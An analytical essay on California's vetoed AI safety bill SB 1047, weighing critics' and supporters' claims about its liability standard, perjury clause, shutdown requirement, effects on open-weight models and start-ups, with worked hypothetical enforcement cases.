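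Reasonable assurance depends on how confident the developer can be that the model is safe, while reasonable care depends on whether it behaved as a sensible company would have. A developer that ran the best tests available and got inconclusive results would have had trouble meeting the June wording, because it would have had no assurance that the model was safe. It might still have taken reasonable care, especially if it responded to the doubt by adding safeguards.

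Critics often described the standard as much stricter than either. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models for certain purposes. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published by the Washington think tank Brookings two days before the veto, treats such claims as false. Its example is a letter from Caltech researchers, who called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible" even though the bill said that practical certainty was not required. Brookings is right about the June text and later versions. The criticism is more understandable for the spring version, because reasonably excluding a possibility is not very far from a guarantee.

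The sponsors partly conceded the point about foresight when they explained the August change. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said the reason was that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every harm. His role made this close to an official account.

Brookings thought the change to a "reasonable care" standard probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", since courts have been applying that standard for hundreds of years. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI who supported the bill, found the new standard "somewhat weak" in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* and feared that companies worth billions or trillions of dollars would "make mincemeat" of it. Another supporter, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz,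 used the change to reassure developers in *Guide to SB 1047*, telling them that nobody would ever have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave courts four things to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
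- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not escape liability just by following a bad plan to the letter.

The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not mention reasonable care. Under a literal reading, a developer could test carefully, wrongly conclude that the risk was acceptable, and still have broken the law. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer knew or should have known, because "unreasonable risk" is the language of negligence law. But the bill did not settle the matter, and this clause is the best support in its text for Li's fear that a developer might be held liable for something it could not have predicted.

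### When the attorney general could sue

The August amendments also changed when the state could sue. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Brookings described the change slightly differently, saying the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, and thought this greatly reduced the bill's power to protect people. Marcus wrote that the bill could now basically be used only "after something really bad happens".

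The final text still let the attorney general sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Only the civil penalty now depended on harm or an imminent threat, so what became the standard account of the change is not quite accurate. The harm could also be far smaller than a critical harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) correctly explained how an injunction could work, giving the example of a court ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before continuing to sell the model. Calvin added that the bar would be high, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. When a reader of Mowshowitz's guide asked whether a developer could now go without a safety protocol, the answer was that this would still be a violation and that the state could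 seek an injunction.

Brookings and Marcus were nevertheless right that the bill had lost much of its force. If a company skipped its tests and the state caught it before any harm occurred, the worst it would have faced, apart from legal costs, was an order to run them. The company would therefore have had little reason to run them earlier.

Before the amendments, Wiener had made the opposite mistake and described the bill as narrower than it was. On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told two of the bill's loudest critics that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The Assembly committee's analysis from two weeks earlier describes a tougher bill. Some remedies required harm or an imminent threat, but the committee mentioned no such condition for the civil penalty.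 The penalty was also larger than in the amended bill, because the state would have calculated it from the whole cost of developing the model, apart from labor, rather than from the cost of computing power alone. Even after the August amendments, the bill was broader than Wiener had claimed in July.

### Did the law already require this?

If the user is to blame for misusing a model, the obvious alternative to SB 1047 is to punish the user. Last replied that the law already did so, and that California lacked prevention. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) also noted that such misuse was already a crime, but concluded that the bill would therefore bring little benefit.

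Last's argument is stronger. Criminal law deters people who expect to be caught and fear the punishment. A hacker employed by a foreign government may do neither, and hardly any hacker could repay $600 million. The developer has money, a known address and some ability to prevent the crime, which are good reasons to make it share responsibility.

Brookings argued instead that developers already shared responsibility for what others did with their models. It said existing tort law, which includes negligence, required AI developers to take reasonable care, and SB 1047 "largely clarifies" what that meant for the most advanced models. Wiener had made the same point to a16z and Y Combinator in July, writing that anyone harmed could already sue the developer of a model of any size, whereas his bill covered only very expensive models and let only the attorney general sue under it. Ketan Ramakrishnan,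 a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that the clarification was valuable because tort law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them.

Some opponents said that liability for misuse would drive developers out of California. If developers already faced that liability, these opponents had to explain why the developers had stayed.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was much smaller than Wiener had suggested. Most people use software under a contract with the developer, and California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract covers the matter. The firm cited Sheen v. Wells Fargo, a 2022 decision by the state's Supreme Court.

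That is a fair description of a developer's dealings with its customers. But people harmed by a blackout or an epidemic would have no contract with the developer, and many would suffer injuries or property damage, not only financial losses. The firm could have made a stronger point about strangers by citing a 2019 case in which the same court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak sue for negligence to recover lost income, even though they had no contract with the gas company. Much of the damage from a large cyberattack would be lost income of this kind.

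It is also uncertain how a court would treat a developer whose model a criminal had misused. Brookings and Wiener both confidently stated the general duty of care, but neither cited a case in which a court had applied it to such a developer.

SB 1047 would also have added much to existing law besides the audits and reports. It would have voided any contract term that tried to shift a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. If related companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could have made them all pay. The bill created no new right for victims to sue, but it could have helped them indirectly, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Brookings was probably right about the basic duty, but "largely clarifies" understates the rest of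 the bill.

### Blenders and bombs

Ng's main argument was that lawmakers should regulate the applications of a technology, not the technology itself. He defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific use of it to meet particular customers' needs. His argument does not depend on whether developers can foresee misuse.

Andrew Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, he wrote, they would either shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He argued that such a law might stop some bombs, but everyone would lose blenders and dialysis machines too. He also noted that no one can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng concluded, crediting the computer scientists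 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that safety is a property of applications, not of technologies or models.

He repeated the motor example in TIME after the August amendments and added one about a pencil maker, who cannot guarantee that nobody will use the pencils to write something illegal. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quoted the motor passage at length and called on Congress to separate users' liability from researchers'. It proposed protections for AI developers modeled on the "good samaritan" rules that shield internet companies. This goes well beyond opposing SB 1047, since it could also remove protections the public already had under tort law.

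Wiener's SB 1047 punished developers for breaking its safety rules, which were about a few very large harms. Ng asks his readers to imagine a broader law, in which the manufacturer pays for any harmful use. Under a law equivalent to SB 1047, a motor maker would have had to check whether its motors gave bomb makers some unusual advantage, and nearly every motor would have passed.

The bill also required the model to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin explained that if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer's model had not materially enabled the harm. The maker of a motor used in a guided bomb contributes very little, because the bomb's builder can buy a motor anywhere, but an AI model that finds a way into a power company's network may supply the one skill the attacker lacked. The bill did not define "materially",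 however, and one of Marcus's readers reasonably asked whether the developers of early computers had materially enabled the Manhattan Project.

A second difference is that a motor maker never sees the motor again, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and refuse them. (Models that anyone can download are much more like motors, which is one reason the argument over them was so fierce.)

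Lawmakers can regulate both a technology and its applications, and they already do so with some motors. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and, separately, their engines, because an engine failure can kill everyone on board. American pharmacies can sell only limited amounts of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, because some buyers use it to make methamphetamine, which is also a crime.

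Part of Ng's point still holds. His examples of successful regulation were a Senate bill on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and federal guidance on fake product reviews. For harms like these, the use matters far more than the model, and a law aimed at the use will work better. SB 1047 left room for such laws but could not replace them. Its thresholds depended on what a model had cost to train, so it would not have covered a cheap model used to make dangerous decisions in a hospital. Newsom later stressed a related gap in his veto message.

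Ng had an even stronger argument about other people's modifications. In June, the Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across the range of modifications for which it would be responsible. Under the text the committee was considering, the original developer stayed responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training had used. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount.

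The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made this problem smaller, because a developer no longer had to be confident about what every altered copy would do. But the developer's protocol still had to describe in detail how its tests dealt with alterations. That requirement gives some support to Ng's objection, since a motor maker would find it hard to test for every change a customer might make to a motor.

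### Could developers go to jail?

One claim in the debate was that SB 1047 could send programmers to prison. It stemmed from the bill's 5 June text, which required a developer seeking an exemption for its model to certify the reasons under penalty of perjury, and a developer without an exemption to certify every year that it was complying with the bill. Perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years in prison.

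Y Combinator's letter turned this into the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a16z was meanwhile running a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The firm's own wording about prison was more careful. The introduction to a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* warned that a developer could go to jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new state agency.

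Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so honest mistakes, wrong predictions about a model and harm caused by a model are not perjury. Under the bill's June text, developers who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would have counted as complying if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they met the bill's other requirements.

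Some critics had a more serious worry, that developers would have to swear to things nobody could know. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, objected to certifying a model before training it, the same catch-22 that the Assembly committee removed in June. In *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, Ng quoted the bill's demand for protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks" and asked how developers could know what that meant when leading researchers disagreed. He noted, correctly, that perjury could lead to fines and jail, but a developer who guesses wrong about an unclear rule has not lied.

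Andreessen Horowitz made the best case against the clause in its August letter. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, then examined what a company's officers would have to swear to each year, including the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent them. These are judgments more than facts. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every danger they could think of, which would protect the company but make the document useless for identifying the serious ones.

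The firm also feared that an officer could be prosecuted for leaving out some dire but unlikely outcome. By its account of the law, that would be perjury only if the officer knew the statement was false. But large companies produce many internal warnings. After a disaster, a prosecutor could search the emails, find an engineer who had predicted it, and argue that the officer who signed the certificate must have known. Brookings mentions this worry about an "ambitious prosecutor" but points out that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely. Even a weak case, though, can disrupt an officer's life for months and probably ruin their career.

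On 15 August Wiener removed the perjury penalty. Officers would still have had to sign much the same assessment of harms, but the bill's remaining penalties for a false one were civil. Brookings guessed that the change might make little practical difference. But it made the claim about jail plainly wrong from then on, and Ng acknowledged the removal in TIME two weeks later.

California's attorney general, an elected politician, would have decided which developers to sue, so some of the worry about political ambition remained. Legislators were more cautious with SB 53 in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded amendments that protected good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

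### A $600 million cyberattack

A hypothetical case shows how the final text of SB 1047 would have worked. A company trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing power, and releases it in 2026. Someone the company has never heard of uses the model to break into the control systems of a regional electricity network, causing a blackout that does $600 million in damage. The company's terms of use forbid hacking.

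To collect a civil penalty, the attorney general would have to convince a court that each of these was more likely than not:

- The company trained a covered model. At this size there would be little to argue about.
- The company broke one of the bill's rules, for instance by failing to take reasonable care over testing or safeguards, or by releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
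- That violation caused the damage. If the company's only fault was to send its yearly statement to the state a month late, the late statement did not cause a blackout.

The state would have to show what the model contributed to the harm, but it would not have to prove a loss of any particular size, though the $600 million loss would be strong evidence that the danger was real. If the model had only repeated instructions that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, the bill would not count the result as a critical harm. If the stranger had first spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a copy, the company could also argue that the altered copy fell outside the bill's definition of a derivative because of an apparent drafting slip.

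The state would have a strong case if the company never tested the model's hacking ability, even though its competitors tested theirs and it had promised to do so in its own protocol. The company would have departed from its own plan and done worse than its peers, and those are two of the four things the court would have to consider. Its lawyers could argue only that tests would not have prevented the attack.

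Now suppose the company did test the model, with methods at least as good as anyone else's, and found that it could help a skilled attacker only slightly. It added safeguards, recorded the results and followed its protocol. The stranger bypassed the safeguards with a trick nobody had seen before. The company would probably win and owe nothing under SB 1047 for the $600 million loss. The state's best remaining argument would be that the release ban did not mention reasonable care. Li and Lekas had this case in mind when they said developers would pay for misuse they could not predict, but the developer here most likely would not pay.

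The hard case lies between these two. The tests show that the model is dangerously good at breaking into industrial systems, and the company releases it anyway behind a filter that it knows people can bypass. The company followed a protocol, but a poor one, and it can hardly argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. A court would have to decide how good the filter needed to be, and in 2024 there was no agreed standard for that.

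If the state won, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 10 percent of $200 million, or $20 million. For a later violation it would be 30 percent, or $60 million. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so the state might argue that failing to test and failing to add safeguards were separate violations, with a combined maximum of $80 million. The money would go into a state law enforcement fund, not to the people who had lost power.

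Even the largest of these figures is small compared with the damage. In the earlier example, $3 million of extra testing lowered the chance of a $600 million attack by one percentage point. The same testing would lower the company's expected penalty for a first violation by at most 1 percent of $20 million, or $200,000, so a company that cared only about the penalty would skip the tests.

But the attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap, and punitive damages if the company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The bill did not specify whose losses the state could claim. If a court awarded the full $600 million, the tests would save the company an expected $6 million and would be worth buying. Victims could also bring their own negligence claims, because the bill left existing law in place. But a shop that had lost only a week's sales would face the same obstacle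 as the businesses near Aliso Canyon.

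## Open source: would the bill have stopped the release of open models?

A company that publishes an AI model's weights gives up the control it would have by running the model only on its own servers. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further, and the company cannot get the copies back. Most people in the 2024 debate called such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because developers often publish the weights but not the training data.

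Brookings wrote that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the best open models of 2024 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50.

Many people used open models for ordinary work. According to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 models derived from it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Alliance is a coalition of companies and universities, including Meta, that favor open AI.

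Opponents of SB 1047 made two complaints about open models, often without distinguishing them. The first was that the bill required developers to be able to shut down models they had already released, which is impossible. The second was that fear of liability would make companies such as Meta stop releasing open models. Readers can check the first complaint against the bill's wording, but the second depends only partly on the wording and much more on a forecast of what companies would do.

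### The shutdown clause

In her Fortune op-ed of 6 August, Li wrote that the bill required every model over a certain threshold to include a "kill switch" that could shut the program down at any time. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete, and that the switch would "devastate the open-source community". She expected students and academic researchers to suffer as well, because they study open models and already have far less data and computing power than large companies.

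The AI Alliance had made a stronger version of this argument against the spring text. Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer no longer controls their copies and cannot shut them down. A built-in switch would not help, because whoever holds the weights can remove it or run the model on a computer with no internet connection. The danger was therefore that developers, unable to comply, would never publish large models, not that they would delete programmers' copies. The Alliance asked for developers' duties to be limited to models they still controlled, and by the end of August legislators had done so for the shutdown requirement.

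It took them several attempts:

| Version of the bill | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Copies that other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | The model and all its copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Included, on a literal reading |
| 5 June | Copies on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster, with an exception for standard licenses | Excluded, if the developer used a standard open license |
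| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Unclear |
| Final text | Training, and any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Excluded |

The bill's April text defined a "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Read literally, it required a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model not held by the government. Wiener probably never meant that. In a 1 July letter to Y Combinator and a16z, he wrote that he had always intended the duty to cover only models under the developer's control, and that he believed the bill had never required more. Brookings also thought that versions before 20 June had "unambiguously required developer control", but the April wording does not support this.

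The California Legislature's 5 June text of the bill made an exception for any model that people had obtained under a license the developer did not negotiate or grant case by case, as in an ordinary open release. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, this addressed the concern among supporters of open models that only closed models could comply. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

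The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection simplified the shutdown clause on 18 June and removed the exception. The new wording, printed two days later, listed "a covered model" without any mention of control, and then "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy could be read as a derivative outside the developer's control, which the developer had no duty to shut down. But it could also be read as still being a covered model, in which case the duty applied.

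The committee clearly meant the bill to be read in a way that spared open models. It said that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware running a model, rather than the model itself, and that the open-source community could "rest easy". California courts often consult committee reports when a law's wording is unclear, so they would probably have adopted this reading. But the committee had replaced a clumsy exception for open models with a sentence that did not clearly exempt them.

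Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that the June amendment had made the limit on the shutdown requirement "crystal clear". On 11 August, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he told Lofgren that a developer had no duty to shut down a model after open-sourcing it. Within days he amended the clause so that "controlled by a developer" applied to covered models as well as derivatives. The change suggests that the June wording was not as clear as he had said.

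Brookings listed the kill switch among the subjects that the bill's opponents had misrepresented, but called Li's claim about it "more ambiguous", because the bill's text when she wrote on 6 August could support either reading. Her claim became false later that month.

Her fear of deletion also had a small basis in the bill's text, though Brookings does not discuss it. The June version let the attorney general respond to harm or an imminent threat by asking a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights. Such an order would have applied to whoever had broken the law, so it would not have covered everyone who had downloaded the model. According to Calvin, the August amendments removed the explicit mention of both remedies.

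Two well-known supporters of the bill, Marcus and Bengio, answered Li publicly. In an open letter to her, Marcus wrote that "as I understand the latest version", the kill switch requirement did not apply to open models once they were out of the developer's control. Bengio made the same point in Fortune, adding that legislators had designed the limit so that open-source developers could comply. Both correctly described what the bill was meant to do. Neither told readers that the bill's wording was open to doubt, though Marcus phrased his claim cautiously.

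The eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom also warned that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around open models, because no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could turn off. Lessig compared the shutdown requirement to requiring circuit breakers in electrical grids, which nobody thinks has ruined the market for electrical goods. He also asked whether the members would want a developer not to shut down a model that was causing mass casualties.

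Lessig went further and argued that circuit breakers would make open models more attractive to businesses, because a company that builds a product on a dangerous model can itself face a negligence claim and should welcome a way to stop the model. This conflicts with his statement just before that the duty did not extend to code other people had adopted. If so, the bill would not give a company using a downloaded model a circuit breaker.

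His argument is stronger when applied to testing. A small business cannot easily find out whether a very large model would help someone attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the business could have read a published safety protocol and an auditor's report before choosing a model to build on.

The final text did contain one shutdown requirement that could affect users of open models. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer's computing resources, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. Hardly any of the programmers Li was worried about would have used nearly that much.

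### Would companies have stopped releasing models?

In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman told California lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Bloomberg Law wrote that opponents' ultimate fear was that Meta and similar companies would close off their models to reduce their liability, leaving small start-ups with nothing to build on.

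The reasoning behind this fear is better than the reasoning about the kill switch, and the August amendments did not dispose of it:

- A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model, repair it or take it back.
- SB 1047 required the developer to consider what other people's altered copies might do.
- So publishing a model carried more legal risk than offering the same model as a paid service.
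- A company earns little directly from a model it gives away, so even a modest extra risk might persuade it to stop.

The first three steps are right or nearly right. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release more difficult if a jury thought it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. It added that the bill would make a difference only where existing negligence law did not already require the same care. Lessig rightly told the members of Congress that misuse alone created no liability. But a developer still had to take reasonable care, which is harder when anyone can remove the safeguards.

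Another clause also caused trouble for open models, though it received much less attention than the kill switch. Before training, a developer would have had to protect a covered model against theft, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications". Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that a duty to prevent such modifications would make it hard to develop or use large open models in California. Nobody can stop strangers from modifying weights they have downloaded. The bill's final text required only "reasonable" protections, suited to the risks, so a court would probably not have required developers to prevent all such changes. The clause also limited the duty for derivatives to those "controlled by the developer", but unlike the final shutdown clause, it did not clearly apply that limit to the covered model itself.

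Two days after Li's op-ed, three organizations central to open-source AI, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, sent Wiener a joint letter (Mozilla, 2024). They objected to having to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about a model's derivatives, and compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. They did not mention shutdown. They also praised the proposed CalCompute cluster and offered to help improve the bill. One week later, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but he did not make the much larger structural changes they had also requested.

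Ng was more hostile. In *California’s proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, written before the August amendments, he described the bill as an attack on open source and made three main arguments:

- **Cost.** Many open-source contributors have no revenue and cannot pay for the lawyers, auditors and lobbyists they would need.
- **Hindsight.** A developer might take precautions that seem reasonable today, and a jury might decide years later that they were not.
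- **Competition.** Companies that wanted to hold back open models could lobby the new Frontier Model Division for rules that made compliance more expensive.

The argument about cost is weak for most of the people it describes, because someone without revenue does not spend $100 million on computing power. Ng was right that the June version could eventually have covered small teams that fine-tuned models. It set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and from 2027 the Division could have changed the amount of computing power that made a fine-tuner a "developer". The August amendments fixed this by adding a $10 million minimum. They also abolished the Division, but a state agency kept the power to adjust the computing thresholds, so companies could still have lobbied it.

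The amendments did not resolve his worry about hindsight, which is more serious for open models. If researchers discover a new way to misuse a model, the developer can quickly block it if the model is closed, but the developer of an open model can't do so after release and has to rely on a court to judge the release by what was known at the time.

The AI Alliance also argued that open models improve safety. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine it for weaknesses, and what they learn helps developers protect both open and closed models. This benefit is real, but fixes protect people less reliably with open models than with ordinary open-source software. People install a fix for a flaw in their web browser because the flaw puts them at risk, but a criminal using an AI model to plan an attack has no reason to install a fix that makes the model refuse.

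Researchers would also have kept access to every open model below the bill's thresholds. In 2024 that included all open models, and the Alliance acknowledged that none had used 10^26 operations. The Alliance still thought the bill seemed "intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level", which assumes that nobody would publish a larger model if they had to test it first.

Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source, but wrote that he did not see openness as "an end in itself". He acknowledged that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He and Ng therefore agreed that the bill would make it harder to publish the most powerful models, but disagreed about whether that was bad. Bengio thought that society should weigh the risks and benefits through a democratic process instead of leaving the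 choice to companies.

His example is not a good match for SB 1047. The open model that people were using to generate child pornography was far below the bill's thresholds, and that crime was not the kind of harm the bill covered. The bill also left the first decision about an open release to the company, and a court would have reviewed that decision only if the attorney general sued. The legislature's democratic role was only to decide that the risk must not be "unreasonable", a word it did not define.

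The last step in the argument is about what companies would do, and the best evidence for it is in Lofgren's letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She wrote that Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of the rules there. This shows that Meta will withhold a model when it dislikes the legal situation. But its main dispute in Europe was over data protection and the use of Europeans' posts for training, so the decision is weak evidence of how Meta would respond to a duty to test for catastrophic risks. Meta also could not have avoided SB 1047 by withholding a model from one market, because Wiener's position was that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California.

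The bill's text supports the opponents' claim that open release would become riskier for developers of the very largest models. Opponents also predicted that Meta would stop releasing its models openly and that start-ups would be left with nothing. That prediction was based on one imperfect precedent, and nobody could have known in 2024 how Meta would respond.

### Three cases under the final text

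Suppose a student downloads a model that cost $2 million to train and spends $500 fine-tuning it to summarize medical papers. The model is far below SB 1047's thresholds, so neither the student nor the original developer has any duties under the bill.

The answer for the student is the same if the original model cost $300 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, confirms that a person who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning "is not a developer and has no obligations". Calvin explained that only a person's own fine-tuning counted, so any fine-tuning other people did before the student downloaded the model doesn't matter. The student could lose out only indirectly, if companies stopped publishing large models.

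Under the bill's final text, a start-up that fine-tuned a covered model would have had to comply only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Many descriptions of the bill, including Lessig's, suggest that the first condition was enough, so that a start-up would have had to comply if it spent $12 million on fine-tuning, regardless of how many operations it used.

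The bill's main thresholds were 10^26 operations and $100 million. If computing power costs roughly what those figures imply, $1 million per 10^24 operations, then $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is 40 percent of the 3 × 10^25 needed to make the start-up a developer, so it would have no duties. Its model would count as a derivative of the original, so the company that trained the original would have had to consider this sort of alteration in its tests.

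If the price of computing power fell by 60 percent, the same $12 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and the start-up would become a developer with all of a developer's duties. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1.2 million, unless a court also counted the original company's spending. A start-up planning a project of this size would have needed a lawyer, which partly supports Ng's complaint about cost, though a company with $12 million for one training run can afford a lawyer.

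**A company openly releases a $300 million model.** The whole argument was about this case. If the company used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, the model is covered and every duty in the bill applies. The company must be able to stop the training and shut down its own copies, but after release it has no duty to shut down anyone else's.

The difficult part is the assessment before release. If the company were offering the model as a paid service, it could rely on refusals and filters to reduce the risk. They do little to reduce the risk of an open release, because the company knows that people will remove them within hours, so it has to assess what the model can do without them.

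Under SB 1047, a company could have published a model's weights if the unprotected model gave an attacker hardly any help beyond what was already available. If the model could guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid, publishing it would almost certainly have posed an "unreasonable risk", and the bill would have forbidden the release. The company could still have sold access to the same model through its own servers with strong safeguards. The bill had the same rule for open and closed models, but in this situation it would have stopped only the open release.

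Other companies' earlier releases would also have mattered, because the company's model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. If an equally capable open model were already available, the company could argue that its own had made no difference. So the bill would have put the greatest burden on the first company to publish a model more dangerous than any before it.

If the company released the model carelessly and someone used it to cause a disaster, it could face a civil penalty of up to $30 million for a first violation and up to $90 million for a later one, in addition to any damages. The company could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

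### Open-weight models since the veto

Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can test the prediction about Meta directly. Later events do show that companies have other reasons for opening or closing their models. In July 2025, ten months after the veto, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba, which had published many open models, launched its flagship, Qwen3-Max, without publishing the weights.

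The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. American and European companies have also released open models since the veto. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 that December.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies' publications under that law are only weak evidence of how SB 1047 would have worked, because SB 53 lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

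A developer can also try to make an open model safer before releasing it, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This method suits open models because it tries to keep the model from learning the skill at all, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the skill, and anyone who gets around the refusal can use it. Someone could still train the model on the missing material, but they would have to find it and know how to use it. Developers control the choice of training data even if, as Ng and others argued in 2024, they can do little about what happens to a model after release.

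A company might remove such material and still find that its new model was much better at hacking than its previous one. If SB 1047 had been law and had covered the model, a court might have had to decide whether removing the material amounted to reasonable care or whether the model's remaining skill still posed an unreasonable risk.

California would also have struggled to enforce the bill against a Chinese company. Wiener said it would apply to any developer that did business in the state, wherever it was based. But an order against a company in China would not have removed the model's weights from the computers of people who had already downloaded them, and Californians who downloaded the model would not have broken any rule in the bill. A developer with offices and assets in the United States would have had much more reason to comply.

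## Innovation: start-ups, competition and whether a state should act

Li's fears for open-source developers were part of a wider complaint that SB 1047 would hold back innovation. Supporters also appealed to innovation. Bengio's reply to Li ran under a headline about how the bill would protect it, and Wiener had put "Innovation" in the bill's official title.

Opponents used the word "innovation" for several independent predictions. They thought the bill would burden start-ups and universities, drive companies out of California, entrench the largest firms and help China. Many added the separate argument that safety rules should be left to Congress.

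Gandhi argued in CalMatters that the choice was not between innovation and safety. The Santa Monica Daily Press also ran his op-ed, under the title *California must not fall for tech industry’s false choices on AI safety*. A law can serve both aims, but tests, audits and lawyers cost money, and it is fair to ask who would have paid for them.

### Start-ups

Li listed start-ups, which she called "little tech", among those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that "the Googles of the world" can set up systems for compliance and monitoring, while start-ups find it much harder. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* argued that developers would face "open-ended liability" for outcomes they could not foresee.

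Supporters answered critics by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold. Bengio thought it ensured that the bill would not hamper small companies, and Aaronson wrote that sparing them was the threshold's whole point. Gandhi expected "business as usual" for most start-ups, though he exaggerated a little when he said the bill targeted companies that spent "hundreds of millions".

Last went further and argued, as a start-up founder himself, that the bill would help companies like his. Most start-ups don't train large models but build products on other companies' models, so they would benefit from safety tests that those companies had paid for. They might still have paid indirectly if developers raised prices to cover the cost.

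The threshold did not exist in February, when the bill still had its clause about similar performance. Ball explained in Hyperdimensional that new open models were matching GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with a small fraction of its parameters. A start-up could therefore have come under the bill by finding a cheaper way to build a state-of-the-art model. Ball was right that the bill applied to start-ups, but legislators had fixed the problem by early June.

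The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted in *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* that the threshold would not protect small companies for long, because more of them would exceed it as computing power became cheaper.

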